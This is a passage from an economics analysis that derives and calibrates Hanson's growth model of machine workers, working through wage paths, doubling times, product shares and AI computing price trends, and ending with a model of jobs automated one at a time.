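where ε is the elasticity of substitution between people and machine workers. If ε is infinite, ρ is 1 and the formula returns to H + U. With a finite elasticity above 1, investors build a few machine workers even when they are very expensive, so the sharp switch point disappears. The ratio of the human wage to what a machine earns is

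human wage / machine earnings = (U/H)^(1/ε)

People become scarcer relative to machines as U grows, and their wage rises relative to what machines earn. Once machines do most of the work, total labor grows at almost the same rate as before, and machine workers per person multiply at about 78 percent a year. A machine's earnings still fall by 35 percent a year. Human wages therefore grow at about

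−35 + 78/ε percent a year

With an elasticity of 10, human wages fall by 27 percent a year. With an elasticity of 4 they fall by 15 percent, and with an elasticity of 2 they rise by 4 percent. Wages switch from rising to falling when the elasticity passes about 2.3. Even when wages rise, people's share of output shrinks toward zero, because output grows much faster.

The threshold depends on how important fixed factors such as land are. If land plays no part and returns are constant, growth keeps accelerating, and the number of machines per person eventually rises fast enough to lift human wages at any finite elasticity. Trammell and Korinek derive a similar result for an economy where capital in general is an imperfect substitute for labor. When they include land and assume that progress makes only capital more productive, wages rise only if ρ is below the combined share of labor and capital,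 which means the elasticity must be below 1 divided by land's share. That limit is 20 if land's share is 5 percent, and about 4.3 if it is the 23 percent left over in Hanson's model.

Trammell and Korinek report that current estimates of the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital are no higher than 1. But these estimates concern machines that cannot yet do whole jobs. They argue that people have a finite set of mental and physical abilities, and that machines with all of these abilities could do any new task people could. This suggests that the elasticity will rise as machines improve. Human wages would keep growing at Hanson's rates only if people remained better than machines at enough valuable work to hold the elasticity below about 2.3, or if buyers insisted on human workers for reasons unrelated to ability.

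## Working out the growth rate

How fast wages fall depends almost entirely on computer prices, while output growth depends on every number in the model: the three product shares, population growth, general technical progress and the fall in computer prices.

### Deriving the growth equation

The first step is to rewrite the production function, Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ, by replacing the amounts of the inputs with their earnings. The original form does not give the growth rate directly because investors decide how much capital and how many computers to build, and those amounts are harder to predict than what each input must earn.

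Let w be the wage and R the rental cost of a computer, (I + g)P. General capital must earn the interest rate I. The marginal products then give

L = αY/w, K = βY/I, M = γY/R

Putting these into the production function and moving every Y to the left side gives

Y^(1−α−β−γ) = constant × A × w^−α × I^−β × R^−γ

The constant has no growth rate, so in growth rates this becomes

(1 − α − β − γ) × g_Y = g_A − α × g_w − β × g_I − γ × g_R

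where g_Y is the growth rate of output. This equation holds both before and after the switch point. On a steady growth path the interest rate is constant, so g_I is zero. The rental cost falls at the same rate as the computer price, so g_R is −g. Only the wage term differs between the two periods.

Before the switch the wage is αY/H, so g_w = g_Y − g_H, where g_H is the growth rate of the human population. Inserting this and collecting the g_Y terms gives

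(1 − β − γ) × g_Y = g_A + α × g_H + γ × g

After the switch the wage equals the rental cost, so g_w = −g and

(1 − α − β − γ) × g_Y = g_A + (α + γ) × g

Hanson writes both results as one formula:

g_Y = (g_A + α̃ × g_H + γ̃ × g) / (1 − β − γ̃)

Here α̃ is the share of inputs that grow only as fast as the human population, and γ̃ is the share of inputs that investors can buy in any quantity at a falling price. Before the switch, α̃ = α and γ̃ = γ. The switch moves labor's share, α, from the first group to the second, so α̃ = 0 and γ̃ = α + γ.

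The formula does not include the level of the interest rate. If people's impatience were 5 percent a year instead of 1 percent, the interest rate after the switch would be 50 percent instead of 46 percent, but output would grow just as fast.

### The base case

Hanson's base case uses α = 0.25, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.02. It assumes that population grows by 1.5 percent a year, general technology improves by 1 percent a year, and computer prices halve every two years, which makes g 34.7 percent.

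Before the switch:

g_Y = (1 + 0.25 × 1.5 + 0.02 × 34.7) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 2.07/0.48 = 4.3 percent

After the switch:

g_Y = (1 + 0.27 × 34.7) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 10.36/0.23 = 45 percent

The doubling time falls from 16 years to about 18 months.

The switch raises the fraction's numerator fivefold, because falling computer prices now have a weight of 0.27 instead of 0.02. It also roughly halves the denominator, from 0.48 to 0.23, because more of the economy's inputs respond to growth. Once investment has fully responded, each percentage point of technical progress adds 2.1 points to output growth before the switch (1/0.48) and 4.3 points after it (1/0.23).

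A reader can check both answers by multiplying each input's growth rate by its product share and adding the results. General capital grows as fast as output, and any input whose price is falling grows at output's rate plus g.

| Input | Growth before | Contribution before | Growth after | Contribution after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General technology | 1.0% | 1.00 | 1.0% | 1.00 |
| Labor (share 0.25) | 1.5% | 0.38 | 79.7% | 19.92 |
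| General capital (share 0.5) | 4.3% | 2.15 | 45.0% | 22.52 |
| Ordinary computers (share 0.02) | 39.0% | 0.78 | 79.7% | 1.59 |
| Output | | 4.31 | | 45.03 |

If the contributions do not add up to the growth rate of output, there is a mistake in the algebra or the program.

### Where the 45 points come from

In the table, general capital makes the largest contribution after the switch, but the size of its contribution is a poor guide to what causes growth. Factories and roads multiply because output is growing for some other reason. Greenwood and Jovanovic (2001) make this criticism of conventional growth accounting in *Accounting for Growth*, noting that technical progress itself causes much of the growth in capital. The growth equation avoids the problem because its numerator contains only the rates that Hanson sets in advance. Dividing each term in the numerator by the denominator gives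 each source's contribution to growth.

| Source of growth (percentage points a year) | Before the switch | After the switch |
|---|---|---|
| General technology | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| Human population | 0.8 | 0 |
| Falling computer prices | 1.4 | 40.7 |
| Total | 4.3 | 45.0 |

Before the switch, cheaper computers account for a third of output growth and, by Hanson's estimate, about 40 percent of technical progress. After the switch, they account for nine-tenths of growth. Human population growth no longer has any effect, because each extra person adds only what a machine worker could have added for the same pay.

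Setting g to zero separates the effect of being able to build workers from the effect of those workers getting cheaper. The table shows the steady growth rate of output in four cases.

| | Computer prices constant | Computer prices halve every two years |
|---|---|---|
| Investors build no machine workers | 2.9% | 4.3% |
| Investors build machine workers | 4.3% | 45% |

Each change on its own adds about 1.5 percentage points to growth, and the two together add 42. In this calibration, then, the ability to build workers does little unless the workers keep getting cheaper. If their price leveled off some years after the switch, growth would drift back toward 4.3 percent, the rate before machine workers existed.

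In Hanson's model, machine workers have a weak effect on growth at constant prices because 23 percent of output goes to fixed factors. Trammell and Korinek put the share of natural resources below 5 percent, with no clear upward trend. They calculate that if land's share is 5 percent, automation alone raises the steady growth rate more than tenfold. With general technology improving by 1 percent a year, their formula gives growth of 1.5 percent before automation and 20 percent after it, even if machines never get cheaper.

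If no input is fixed in supply, growth can be fast even without technical progress. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) study such an economy, with constant returns and constant hardware prices. Its growth depends on how quickly it can afford more machines and equipment. They estimate that hardware with the computing power of a human brain costs about 15,000 dollars per worker. If software could use that hardware as efficiently as a brain does, output would grow by more than 30 percent a year as long as people saved at least a fifth of it.

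Erdil and Besiroglu summarize Hanson's result as growth rising to roughly the pace at which computing improves. That is accurate for the base case, but partly by coincidence. After the switch, falling prices contribute g × 0.27/0.23 to growth, which is close to g only because the combined share of labor and computers (0.27) is close to the share left for fixed factors (0.23).

In Restrepo's model, once machines do all the work that growth requires, output grows exactly as fast as the economy's stock of computing power. In Hanson's model, that stock grows by 80 percent a year but output grows by only 45 percent. The results differ because production in Restrepo's model requires only computing power and labor, while production in Hanson's also requires general capital, which does not get cheaper, and fixed factors, which do not grow.

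### The same formula in studies of American growth

The pre-switch half of the equation is ordinary economics. Greenwood and Jovanovic derive the same formula for an economy in which equipment gets cheaper and buildings do not, with the amount of labor held fixed. They use a share of 0.17 for equipment and 0.13 for buildings, a 4 percent annual improvement in equipment technology, measured by its falling price, and 0.38 percent for general technology. The formula then gives

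(0.38 + 0.17 × 4) / (1 − 0.13 − 0.17) = 1.5 percent a year

They attribute 63 percent of postwar American growth to better and cheaper equipment and 35 percent to general technology. Whelan's *Balanced Growth Revisited* (2000) separates durable goods from everything else and reaches an equivalent formula. It attributes 58 percent of the growth in output per hour to progress in making durable goods.

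These results support the idea that a falling price for one kind of capital can drive much of an economy's growth. They are not evidence about growth after the switch, because labor in both studies is something investors cannot buy. Both studies also assume constant returns, which would rule out a steady growth rate after the switch.

Trammell and Korinek's version of the model with land does cover the period after the switch. Its growth rates before and after the switch match the formula above when β and g_A are zero, even though Trammell and Korinek assume a constant saving rate.

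### The years just after the switch

The growth equation compares two steady paths and omits the transition between them, which could be long. The return on general capital has to rise from 5.3 to 46 percent, and it can rise only as output grows faster than the stock of factories, roads and training.

A simple simulation gives a rough idea of how long growth takes to rise. Suppose people keep investing 43 percent of output, the share implied by the old steady path, and divide it so that general capital and computers stay equally profitable. Growth jumps from 4.3 to about 14 percent at the switch, as most investment moves into machine workers. It reaches 18 percent after about 11 years and 25 percent after about 19. If people instead invested 76 percent of output from the first day, the share implied by the new steady path, growth would still start at only 17 percent.

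The earlier table of wages and output, in which growth jumped to 45 percent at once, therefore greatly overstates output in the first decade. An 18-month doubling time applies to an economy where computer prices have kept halving for decades after machine workers became profitable. After 19 years of halving every two years, a machine worker would cost about 1/700 of what it cost at the switch.

### Is the estimate conservative?

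Hanson calls the estimate conservative mainly because technical progress in the model keeps its old pace even when the economy grows ten times faster, and because returns to scale are diminishing. Growth theorists often prefer constant or increasing returns. The product shares are also conservative, and modestly higher ones would shorten the doubling time considerably.

Other assumptions make the estimate too high. The most important is that computer prices keep falling forever, which accounts for 41 of the 45 points. In the model, everything a machine worker needs also gets cheaper at that rate. If the machine needs a mechanical body as well, and bodies get cheaper more slowly than chips, then part of labor's share belongs with general capital, where it adds less to growth. Jobs that only people can do would also slow growth.

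Fixed factors could also restrict growth more than the model allows. In a Cobb-Douglas production function, enough machines can always make up for scarce land, so land slows growth but never stops it. Trammell and Korinek describe the alternative, in which machines are a poor substitute for some fixed resource and its scarcity eventually stops growth. They consider this unlikely in the foreseeable future, partly because people use less than one five-thousandth as much energy as the Earth receives from sunlight.

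Ignoring depreciation does not change the steady growth rate. Wear at a constant rate raises the rental cost, but that cost still falls at rate g. With depreciation, capital and output are lower at every date but grow just as fast. The assumption that factories can deliver any number of machines at once is harder to justify, because an economy that doubles every 18 months must also double its factories, mines and power plants in that time.

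## Choosing the parameters

The base case depends on six numbers: three product shares, population growth, general technical progress and the halving time of computer prices. We can't vary them independently, because together they must reproduce the economy's current growth rate. If we raise all three shares by 20 percent and leave the other numbers unchanged, growth before the switch rises from 4.3 to 6.1 percent and no longer matches the current rate.

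General technology is the natural number to adjust in response. Economists have no direct measure of it and infer it from whatever growth the other inputs leave unexplained. Solving the pre-switch growth equation for it gives

g_A = (1 − β − γ) × g_0 − α × g_H − γ × g

where g_0 is output growth before the switch. Call the share of the fixed factors φ, so that φ = 1 − α − β − γ. Putting this value of g_A into the post-switch equation and simplifying gives

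growth after the switch = g_0 + (α/φ) × (g_0 − g_H + g)

The second bracket is the rate at which machine workers get cheaper relative to people before the switch. Wages rise at g_0 − g_H, or 2.8 percent a year, and the cost of a machine falls at g, or 34.7 percent a year, so the cost of a machine relative to wages falls at 37.5 percent a year. Multiplying this rate by 0.25/0.23 and adding 4.3 percentage points gives the familiar 45 percent.

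The shares of general capital and ordinary computers now matter only through φ, so the main choices are the ratio of labor's share to the fixed share and how fast machine workers get cheaper.

### How much of the economy is fixed

Hanson's shares leave 23 percent of output to fixed factors, while Trammell and Korinek put the share of natural resources below 5 percent. The choice between these figures greatly affects the doubling time.

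Hanson tested a smaller fixed share by raising all three product shares by 20 percent, to 0.30, 0.60 and 0.024, which leaves a fixed share of 0.076. He lowered the growth rate of general technology to keep growth before the switch at its base-case rate, and the calibration formula puts the lower rate at 0.34 percent a year. The ratio α/φ rises from 1.1 to 3.9, growth after the switch is 152 percent a year, and output doubles in 5.5 months, which Hanson reports as "less than 6 months".

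To reach a fixed share of 5 percent, we multiply each of the original shares by 0.95/0.77. They become 0.308, 0.617 and 0.025, and the growth rate of general technology falls to 0.23 percent a year. After the switch, output grows 235 percent a year and doubles in about 3.5 months.

That answer assumes that the extra 18 percentage points are divided among labor, capital and computers in proportion to their old shares. The doubling time is 4.3 months if all 18 points go to general capital, and 2.5 months if they all go to labor.

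Trammell and Korinek give a compact formula that explains why the results explode as the sum approaches one. Let ᾱ be the combined share of every input that investment can increase once machines can replace labor, which makes land's share 1 − ᾱ. (One sentence of their review gives the two shares in reverse order, but the production function beside it settles the matter.) Those inputs eventually grow as fast as output and contribute ᾱ × g_Y to growth, while land contributes nothing. So

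g_Y = g_A + ᾱ × g_Y, which means g_Y = g_A / (1 − ᾱ)

This is Hanson's post-switch equation with constant computer prices. Each percentage point of technical progress adds 1/(1 − ᾱ) points to output growth, because the extra output is invested in machines and factories that raise output again. This multiplier rises from 4.3 when the shares sum to 0.77 to 20 at 0.95 and 100 at 0.99. It also applies to falling computer prices. With a sum of 0.99, Hanson's economy would double every three weeks.

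When the fixed share is small, the doubling time is also too sensitive to it to use as a forecast. Reducing the share from 23 to 22 percent shortens the doubling time from 18 months to 17, but reducing it from 5 to 4 percent shortens the doubling time by a fifth, from 3.5 months to 2.8. Nobody can measure the share of natural resources across a whole economy to within one percentage point. With a 5 percent fixed share, people with the logarithmic utility Hanson suggests would also invest about 95 percent of output. A lower constant saving rate would give the same steady growth rate but a smaller economy at every date.

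Natural resources may not be the only fixed factor. Trammell and Korinek point out that the same mathematics applies if the fixed factor is a set of worker skills that neither machines nor other workers can acquire. Work that only people can do would have a similar effect. If these additional factors bring the fixed share to 10 percent, output doubles in a little over seven months. Hanson's 23 percent is hard to justify with land and minerals alone, so his estimate is conservative on this parameter.

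### How fast computers get cheaper

The halving time of computer prices affects the result more predictably. If prices halve every year instead of every two years, growth after the switch is 83 percent and output doubles in 10 months. If they halve every four years, growth is 26 percent and output doubles in 32 months. If general technology is left at 1 percent in the four-year case, output doubles in 34 months, but growth before the switch is only 3.6 percent.

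Hanson based his assumption that the price of computing halves every two years on 1990s hardware, and it is still roughly accurate. Epoch AI divided the computing performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 by what buyers spent on them. Performance per dollar rose about 49 percent a year, so the price of a given amount of computing halved every 1.7 years, a continuous rate of decline of 40 percent a year. Using this rate in the model shortens the doubling time from 18 to 16 months. Epoch AI's 90 percent confidence interval for the growth in performance per dollar, 36 to 66 percent a year, gives doubling times between 13 and 20 months.

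The 49 percent figure is in constant dollars, which is what the model needs, because P measures computers in units of output. In ordinary dollars the improvement was 45 percent a year.

A longer comparison gives almost the same rate. Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the company's P100 did at its launch in 2016. Over nine years, that is a continuous growth rate of 40 percent a year.

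The pace within the three-year period was very uneven. Performance per dollar rose at only 6 percent a year from the start of 2023 to the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Hanson's model would have predicted a doubling time of about five years if fitted to the first stretch and 10 months if fitted to the second. A steady growth path needs a rate that lasts for decades, so a short run of prices is poor evidence for either a fast or a slow path.

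Epoch AI's measure also differs from the price of a machine worker. It uses the peak performance on a chip's specification sheet, though memory and the connections between chips often limit what a system achieves. It includes the price of the accelerator but not of the server around it. For the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, it uses the procurement cost, which leaves out a designer's margin and so is lower than what an outside buyer would pay.

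AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, depend heavily on memory and connections. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of its recent findings, reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Peak performance therefore understates how quickly the newest hardware has improved at running agents, which is the work closest to a machine worker's.

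### The cost of an AI result

Machine labor gets cheaper partly because of hardware and partly because better software gets more work out of the same chip. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, an exam in PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

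Across five benchmarks, the cost fell 13-fold a year. Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), the full report behind the article, puts the fall at 47 percent a quarter. Roodman and Bye say this is six times as fast as the fall in the price of computing. That fits the hardware figures, since a 13-fold yearly fall is a continuous rate of 256 percent, and a sixth of that is 43 percent.

It is tempting to put this figure straight into the growth formula as g. Before the switch, Hanson's other numbers then give

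g_Y = (1 + 0.25 × 1.5 + 0.02 × 256) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 13.6 percent

The world economy is growing at about 3 percent a year, but the calculation gives 11.5 percent even if general technology doesn't improve at all. For that figure to fall to 4.3 percent, general technology would have to get worse by 3.4 percent every year.

The 13-fold fall and the 2 percent share may each be right on its own, but they cover different purchases. A price index and a product share have to cover the same ones. The share covers everything that businesses use as computers, including office machines and payroll servers, and very little of that gets 13 times cheaper in a year. If general technology adds 1 percent a year and growth is to stay at 4.3 percent, something whose price falls 13-fold a year can have a share of at most 0.3 percent. Without general progress, the limit is 0.7 percent.

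Actual spending on AI fits within that limit. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, one of the largest AI developers, was spending close to 40 billion dollars a year on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or 0.14 percent of the 29 trillion dollar American economy. If the price falls 13-fold each year, a share of 0.14 percent adds about a third of a percentage point to growth directly and about 0.7 points once investment has fully responded, which is compatible with present growth.

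The national accounts may miss some of the gain, but they could not miss nine percentage points of growth a year. Zhu (2026) notes in *The Price of Intelligence* that the US consumer price index tracks the price of each software product without adjusting for improvements in quality. The share limits how much growth can go unmeasured in this way.

#### Frontier prices and average prices

Not all buyers choose the cheapest model that can do the job. A product share is an average over everyone's spending, so it needs an average price. Zhu built one from 21,024 posted prices for text and code models, together with a capability score he estimated for each model from benchmark results.

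He computed the index in two ways. A matched-model index follows each product's own price from month to month. A hedonic index uses a regression to estimate how prices change at constant quality. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the matched-model index fell at a continuously compounded rate of 7 percent a year and the hedonic index at 51 percent. They differ because AI companies rarely cut the price of an existing model. Instead, they release a better one at a similar price, and the matched-model index misses the improvement.

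The hedonic figure is uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from 11 to 89 percent, and it depends on which benchmarks are used for the capability score. Zhu flagged six benchmarks for signs that test questions had leaked into training data. Removing them hardly changed the models' ranking, but it lowered the estimated rate by 40 to 51 percentage points under two of his three statistical treatments. In Hanson's formula, a 40-point change in g shifts growth after the switch by 43 points, slightly more than the whole speed-up in the base case.

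Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimate in *The Price of Progress* that the cost of achieving a given benchmark score falls 5- to 10-fold a year for models with the best available combination of price and performance. For all models together, the decline is almost half as fast. They attribute about a 3-fold yearly reduction to better algorithms, after dividing out cheaper hardware and using models that anyone can run to limit the effect of competition on profit margins.

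#### A separate price for machine workers

Hanson gives ordinary computers and machine workers the same price, but the formula still works if the two get cheaper at different speeds. After the switch, the wage falls with the price of machine workers, at a rate we can call g_U. Repeating the calibration with separate rates gives

growth after the switch = g_0 + (α/φ) × (g_0 − g_H + g_U)

The price of ordinary computers drops out of the calculation because the calibration adjusts general technology to cancel its effect on growth before the switch. So present growth rules out a 13-fold yearly fall in the price of all computers, but it doesn't limit how fast machine workers could get cheaper. If their price fell 13-fold a year while Hanson's shares stayed the same, output would grow by 286 percent a year and double in about three months.

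Two things count against using the 13-fold figure this way. First, the fall in cost slows down. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a given level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. The cost of a machine worker that does a fixed job would fall at the slower rate for most of its history, and a 4.7-fold annual fall gives a doubling time of 4.7 months. Second, even this slower fall would have to continue for decades.

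The price of an exam answer may also be a poor measure of the price of a finished job, which involves failed attempts, checking and longer chains of work. Zhu looked for a fall in the quality-adjusted price of a completed task and could not establish one, though his data for this were weak. They covered only a few of the cheapest models, and he applied one measurement of how much text each model produces to earlier months.

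Gundlach and colleagues add that the cost of running the best models has risen 3- to 18-fold a year, because these models are larger and do more reasoning. They associate about half the progress on GPQA Diamond with higher spending per question. A job that needs the best model may therefore not get cheaper until ordinary models can do it.

Hardware prices have the longest record and give a more cautious value for g_U. Adding a threefold yearly gain from algorithms to the hardware trend gives a continuous rate of 150 percent and a doubling time of 4.9 months. How much of that gain to include depends on how long better algorithms can keep reducing the computing a job requires, and a few years of data are not enough to determine that.

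### Labor's share today

Workers received 52.7 percent of output in American nonfarm business in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Productivity and Costs*, 2026). Hanson's α is less than half as large because his general capital includes education and training, so α covers only what an untrained worker would earn.

Using 0.527 for α without changing β counts education twice. The shares then sum to 1.047, and the post-switch formula gives a negative growth rate. The formula doesn't apply in this case, because growth keeps accelerating and the economy has no steady path. The negative rate therefore doesn't mean that the economy shrinks.

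Labor's official share of 53 percent can help test Hanson's other shares. If untrained labor accounts for 25 percent of output, education and training account for about 28. Hanson's 50 percent for general capital includes education and training, so about 22 percent is left for factories, roads and everything else. In the American data, 47 percent of output goes to something other than labor, and subtracting 5 percent for natural resources and 2 percent for computers leaves about 40, well above Hanson's 22. Part of the difference may be profits that do not depend on how much capital a company has, but much of it is probably a return on capital that investors can reproduce. The accounts therefore support a sum of shares above 0.77.

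The choice of α depends on whether the price of a machine worker includes skills as well as raw labor. It might, because a trained program can be copied, whereas each person needs years of education. In that case α should be 0.527 instead of 0.25, with β reduced to avoid counting skills twice. If the fixed share stays at 23 percent, growth after the switch is then 90 percent a year and the doubling time falls to 9 months.

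The opposite adjustment is reasonable if much of the work needs a mechanical body whose price falls slowly. Moving 10 percentage points of output from labor to general capital lowers α to 0.15 and raises the doubling time to 29 months.

In Hanson's model, wages fall with the price of machines after the switch. American hourly pay, adjusted for consumer prices, rose 0.7 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, so the record-low labor share is not a sign that the switch has begun.

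### Computing's share today

Trammell and Korinek put American spending on information processing equipment in 2024 at 0.5 trillion dollars, or 1.7 percent of the 29 trillion dollar GDP. This is investment, while γ is what computers earn, but the two are almost equal in Hanson's economy before the switch. Each year, investors add computers worth (g_0 + g), or 39 percent, of the existing stock's value, and the stock earns (I + g), or 40 percent, of its value. Spending of 1.7 percent therefore implies a γ of about 1.8 percent, so Hanson's 2 percent remains a good estimate.

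The share of output spent on computers may not stay constant. If it does, and hardware prices keep falling at the current rate, the stock of computers should grow about 1.6-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that AI computing capacity is growing 2.6-fold a year, so spending on AI computers is rising much faster than output.

A different share would change the forecast very little. Raising γ to 4 percent while holding α and β fixed shortens the doubling time from 18 months to 17, and lowering γ to 1 percent lengthens it to 19. Present growth also limits the share to 4.6 percent if computer prices halve every two years, because a larger share would imply that general technology is getting worse.

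### Population, general technology and world growth

Hanson assumed that population grows 1.5 percent a year. The International Labour Organization's *World Employment and Social Outlook* (2025) forecast world output growth of 2.8 percent for 2025. Output per person grew 1.9 percent in 2024, according to the United Nations' *Decent work and economic growth*. The difference suggests that population is growing about 0.9 percent a year, although the figures are for different years.

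The human input in the model is workers, however, and the same ILO report forecast employment growth of 1.5 percent, which is Hanson's number. The choice hardly matters, because population growth has an effect after the switch only through the calibration, and lowering it to 0.9 percent changes the doubling time by about a week.

Slower world growth has a slightly larger effect. If we match the model to growth of 2.8 percent instead of 4.3, the doubling time after the switch is 20 months. American figures give nearly the same answer. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that output grew 2.7 percent a year and hours worked grew 0.4 percent a year from the end of 2019 to the third quarter of 2026. Using these as g_0 and g_H, we get general technology growth of 0.5 percent a year and a doubling time of 19 months.

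Official productivity growth is not a substitute for g_A because it measures output per hour, which also rises when workers get more equipment. The American figure over the same period is 2.3 percent a year. Using it as g_A in the formula gives growth of 6.4 percent before the switch, more than twice the growth the same release reports. Even a large error in g_A would have a modest effect after the switch. With no general technological progress at all, the economy would still double every 20 months.

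### All cases together

Unless a row lists other values, the table uses shares of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.02, population growth of 1.5 percent and computer prices that halve every two years. General technology takes the value that produces the growth rate in the second column, except in the two rows where it is fixed in advance. All growth rates are continuous.

| Case | Growth before the switch | General technology | Growth after the switch | Doubling time after the switch |
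|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 4.3% | 1.0% | 45% | 18 months |
| Fixed share 10%, other shares scaled up | 4.3% | 0.4% | 114% | 7.3 months |
| Hanson's test, shares up 20% | 4.3% | 0.3% | 152% | 5.5 months |
| Fixed share 5%, other shares scaled up | 4.3% | 0.2% | 235% | 3.5 months |
| Fixed share 5%, the rest added to general capital | 4.3% | 0.2% | 192% | 4.3 months |
| Fixed share 1%, other shares scaled up | 4.3% | 0.1% | 1,209% | 3 weeks |
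| Labor share 0.527, fixed share still 23% | 4.3% | 1.8% | 90% | 9.2 months |
| Labor share 0.15, fixed share still 23% | 4.3% | 0.7% | 29% | 29 months |
| Computing share 0.01 | 4.3% | 1.4% | 43% | 19 months |
| Computing share 0.04 | 4.3% | 0.2% | 49% | 17 months |
| Computer prices halve every year | 4.3% | 0.3% | 83% | 10 months |
| Computer prices halve every 1.7 years (current hardware) | 4.3% | 0.9% | 51% | 16 months |
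| Computer prices halve every four years | 4.3% | 1.3% | 26% | 32 months |
| Zhu's hedonic index as the computer price | 4.3% | 0.7% | 63% | 13 months |
| Zhu's matched-model index as the computer price | 4.3% | 1.6% | 15% | 56 months |
| 13-fold yearly fall for all computers, technology fixed | 13.6% | 1.0% | 305% | 2.7 months |
| 13-fold yearly fall for machine workers only | 4.3% | 1.0% | 286% | 2.9 months |
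| Population growth 0.9% | 4.3% | 1.2% | 46% | 18 months |
| No general technical progress | 2.2% | 0% | 41% | 20 months |
| World growth 2.8%, population growth 0.9% | 2.8% | 0.4% | 43% | 20 months |
| The same, with current hardware prices | 2.8% | 0.3% | 48% | 17 months |
| The same, with current hardware prices and fixed share 5% | 2.8% | −0.3% | 261% | 3.2 months |

Current values for hardware prices, population and world growth nearly cancel out, leaving a doubling time of 17 months if Hanson's shares are right. With a fixed share of 5 percent, the same values imply that general technology is getting slightly worse, most likely because scaling up all the shares has made the computing share too large for the world economy. Moving a little of the computing share to general capital eliminates this implied decline without changing the 3.2 months, because α and φ stay the same.

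## Letting machines take over jobs one at a time

In the simplest model, computers earn about 2 percent of output until their price falls below a single threshold, and then they can compete for every human job at once. Real automation is more gradual, because a machine that is cheap enough for one job is still too expensive or too clumsy for another. Hanson therefore built a second model in which computers take over one type of job after another.

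### Ranking jobs by human advantage

The second model replaces the single input called labor with a continuum of job types, numbered by θ from 0 to 1. Each type has a human advantage a(θ), the number of machines needed to do as much of that job as one person does. The numbering puts the jobs in order, so a(θ) rises with θ. If h(θ) people and m(θ) machines work in job θ, the job contributes

f(θ) = a(θ) × h(θ) + m(θ)

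The plus sign makes people and machines substitutes within a job. The jobs then combine in the Cobb-Douglas way, which makes them complements:

ln Y = ln A + β ln K + ρ × (the average of ln f(θ) over all jobs)

Here ρ is the combined product share of all jobs and is unrelated to the earlier substitution parameter ρ. M now counts every computer, because ordinary computers and machine workers differ only in the jobs they do.

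An employer filling job θ can pay one person the wage w, or rent a(θ) machines at the rental cost R, which is still (I + g)P. The person is cheaper if a(θ) is greater than w/R. People earn the same wage in every job they hold, since otherwise they would move. There is therefore a single border job b, with machines doing everything below it and people doing everything above it. At the border the two cost the same, so

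w = a(b) × R

If a worker's wage is $50,000 and a machine rents for $10,000, machines do every job in which five machines produce more than one worker does.

The number of machines follows from the product shares. All job types have the same share, so machines together earn ρbY and people together earn ρ(1 − b)Y. One machine then earns ρbY/M and one person earns ρ(1 − b)Y/H. Putting these into the border condition gives

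M/H = a(b) × b/(1 − b)

If machines do 20 percent of jobs and the advantage at the border is five, the economy has 5 × 0.2/0.8 = 1.25 machines per person.

### When the wage peaks

The human wage is ρ(1 − b)Y/H, so it depends on output per person and on the fraction of jobs that people still do. In growth rates,

wage growth = growth of output per person − rate at which the human share of jobs shrinks

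The wage rises as long as output per person grows faster, in percentage terms, than people's share of jobs shrinks. If people go from doing 80 percent of jobs to 78 percent in a year, their share shrinks by 2.5 percent, and with output per person growing by 2.8 percent, the wage still rises a little. If they go from 80 to 76 percent, their share shrinks by 5 percent, and with the same growth in output per person, the wage falls by more than 2 percent. The wage peaks when the two rates are equal.

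The border condition gives a second expression for the same wage. With a constant interest rate, R falls at rate g, so wage growth is also the growth of a(b) minus g. Setting the two expressions equal gives an equation that governs the whole transition:

growth of a(b) + rate at which the human share shrinks = growth of output per person + g

At Hanson's base-case rates, the right side is 2.8 + 34.7 = 37.5 percent a year. Cheaper machines and richer customers push the border upward, and how far it moves depends on the left side. If the next jobs are much harder for machines than the last ones, a(b) rises quickly and people lose few jobs, but they lose many if the next jobs are only slightly harder.

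If human advantage has an upper limit, a(b) must eventually stop growing, and from that point wages fall as fast as computer prices, as in the one-sector model. If there is no upper limit, wages can keep rising forever, but Hanson adds that this also requires the advantage to grow quickly enough as b approaches 1.

A simple case shows how quickly. Let a(b) be proportional to (1 − b)^−k, so that k measures how steeply the advantage climbs as human jobs run out. With k equal to 1, the advantage at the border doubles each time the number of human jobs halves. Wage growth is then

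(k × growth of output per person − g) / (1 + k)

and wages rise only if k exceeds g divided by the growth of output per person. Once machines do nearly everything and output is growing 45 percent a year, that limit is 0.8. Wages grow 4 percent a year if k is 1 and fall 9 percent a year if k is 0.5, although the advantage has no upper limit in either case. People's share of output shrinks toward zero in both.

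### Hanson's four-year transition

In an example from Hanson, the job at the 75th percentile has three times the human advantage of the job at the 25th, computer prices halve every two years, and output per person grows 22 percent a year. Machines then go from doing 25 percent of jobs to 75 percent in four years.

To check this, rewrite the border condition as

a(b)/(1 − b) = ρ × (Y/H)/R

During the transition, a(b) triples and the human share of jobs falls from three quarters to one quarter, so the left side rises ninefold. On the right, R falls to a quarter of its initial level in four years, which contributes a factor of 4. Output per person must therefore grow by a factor of 2.25, which is almost exactly what 22 percent annual growth produces over four years. The 22 percent rate is compounded annually, unlike most of Hanson's growth rates, and is equivalent to a continuous rate of 20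 percent.

The other results follow from the same numbers.

| | Machines do 25% of jobs | Machines do 75% of jobs | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human advantage at the border | 1 | 3 | ×3 |
| Rental cost of a machine | 1 | 0.25 | ÷4 |
| Human wage | 1 | 0.75 | −25% |
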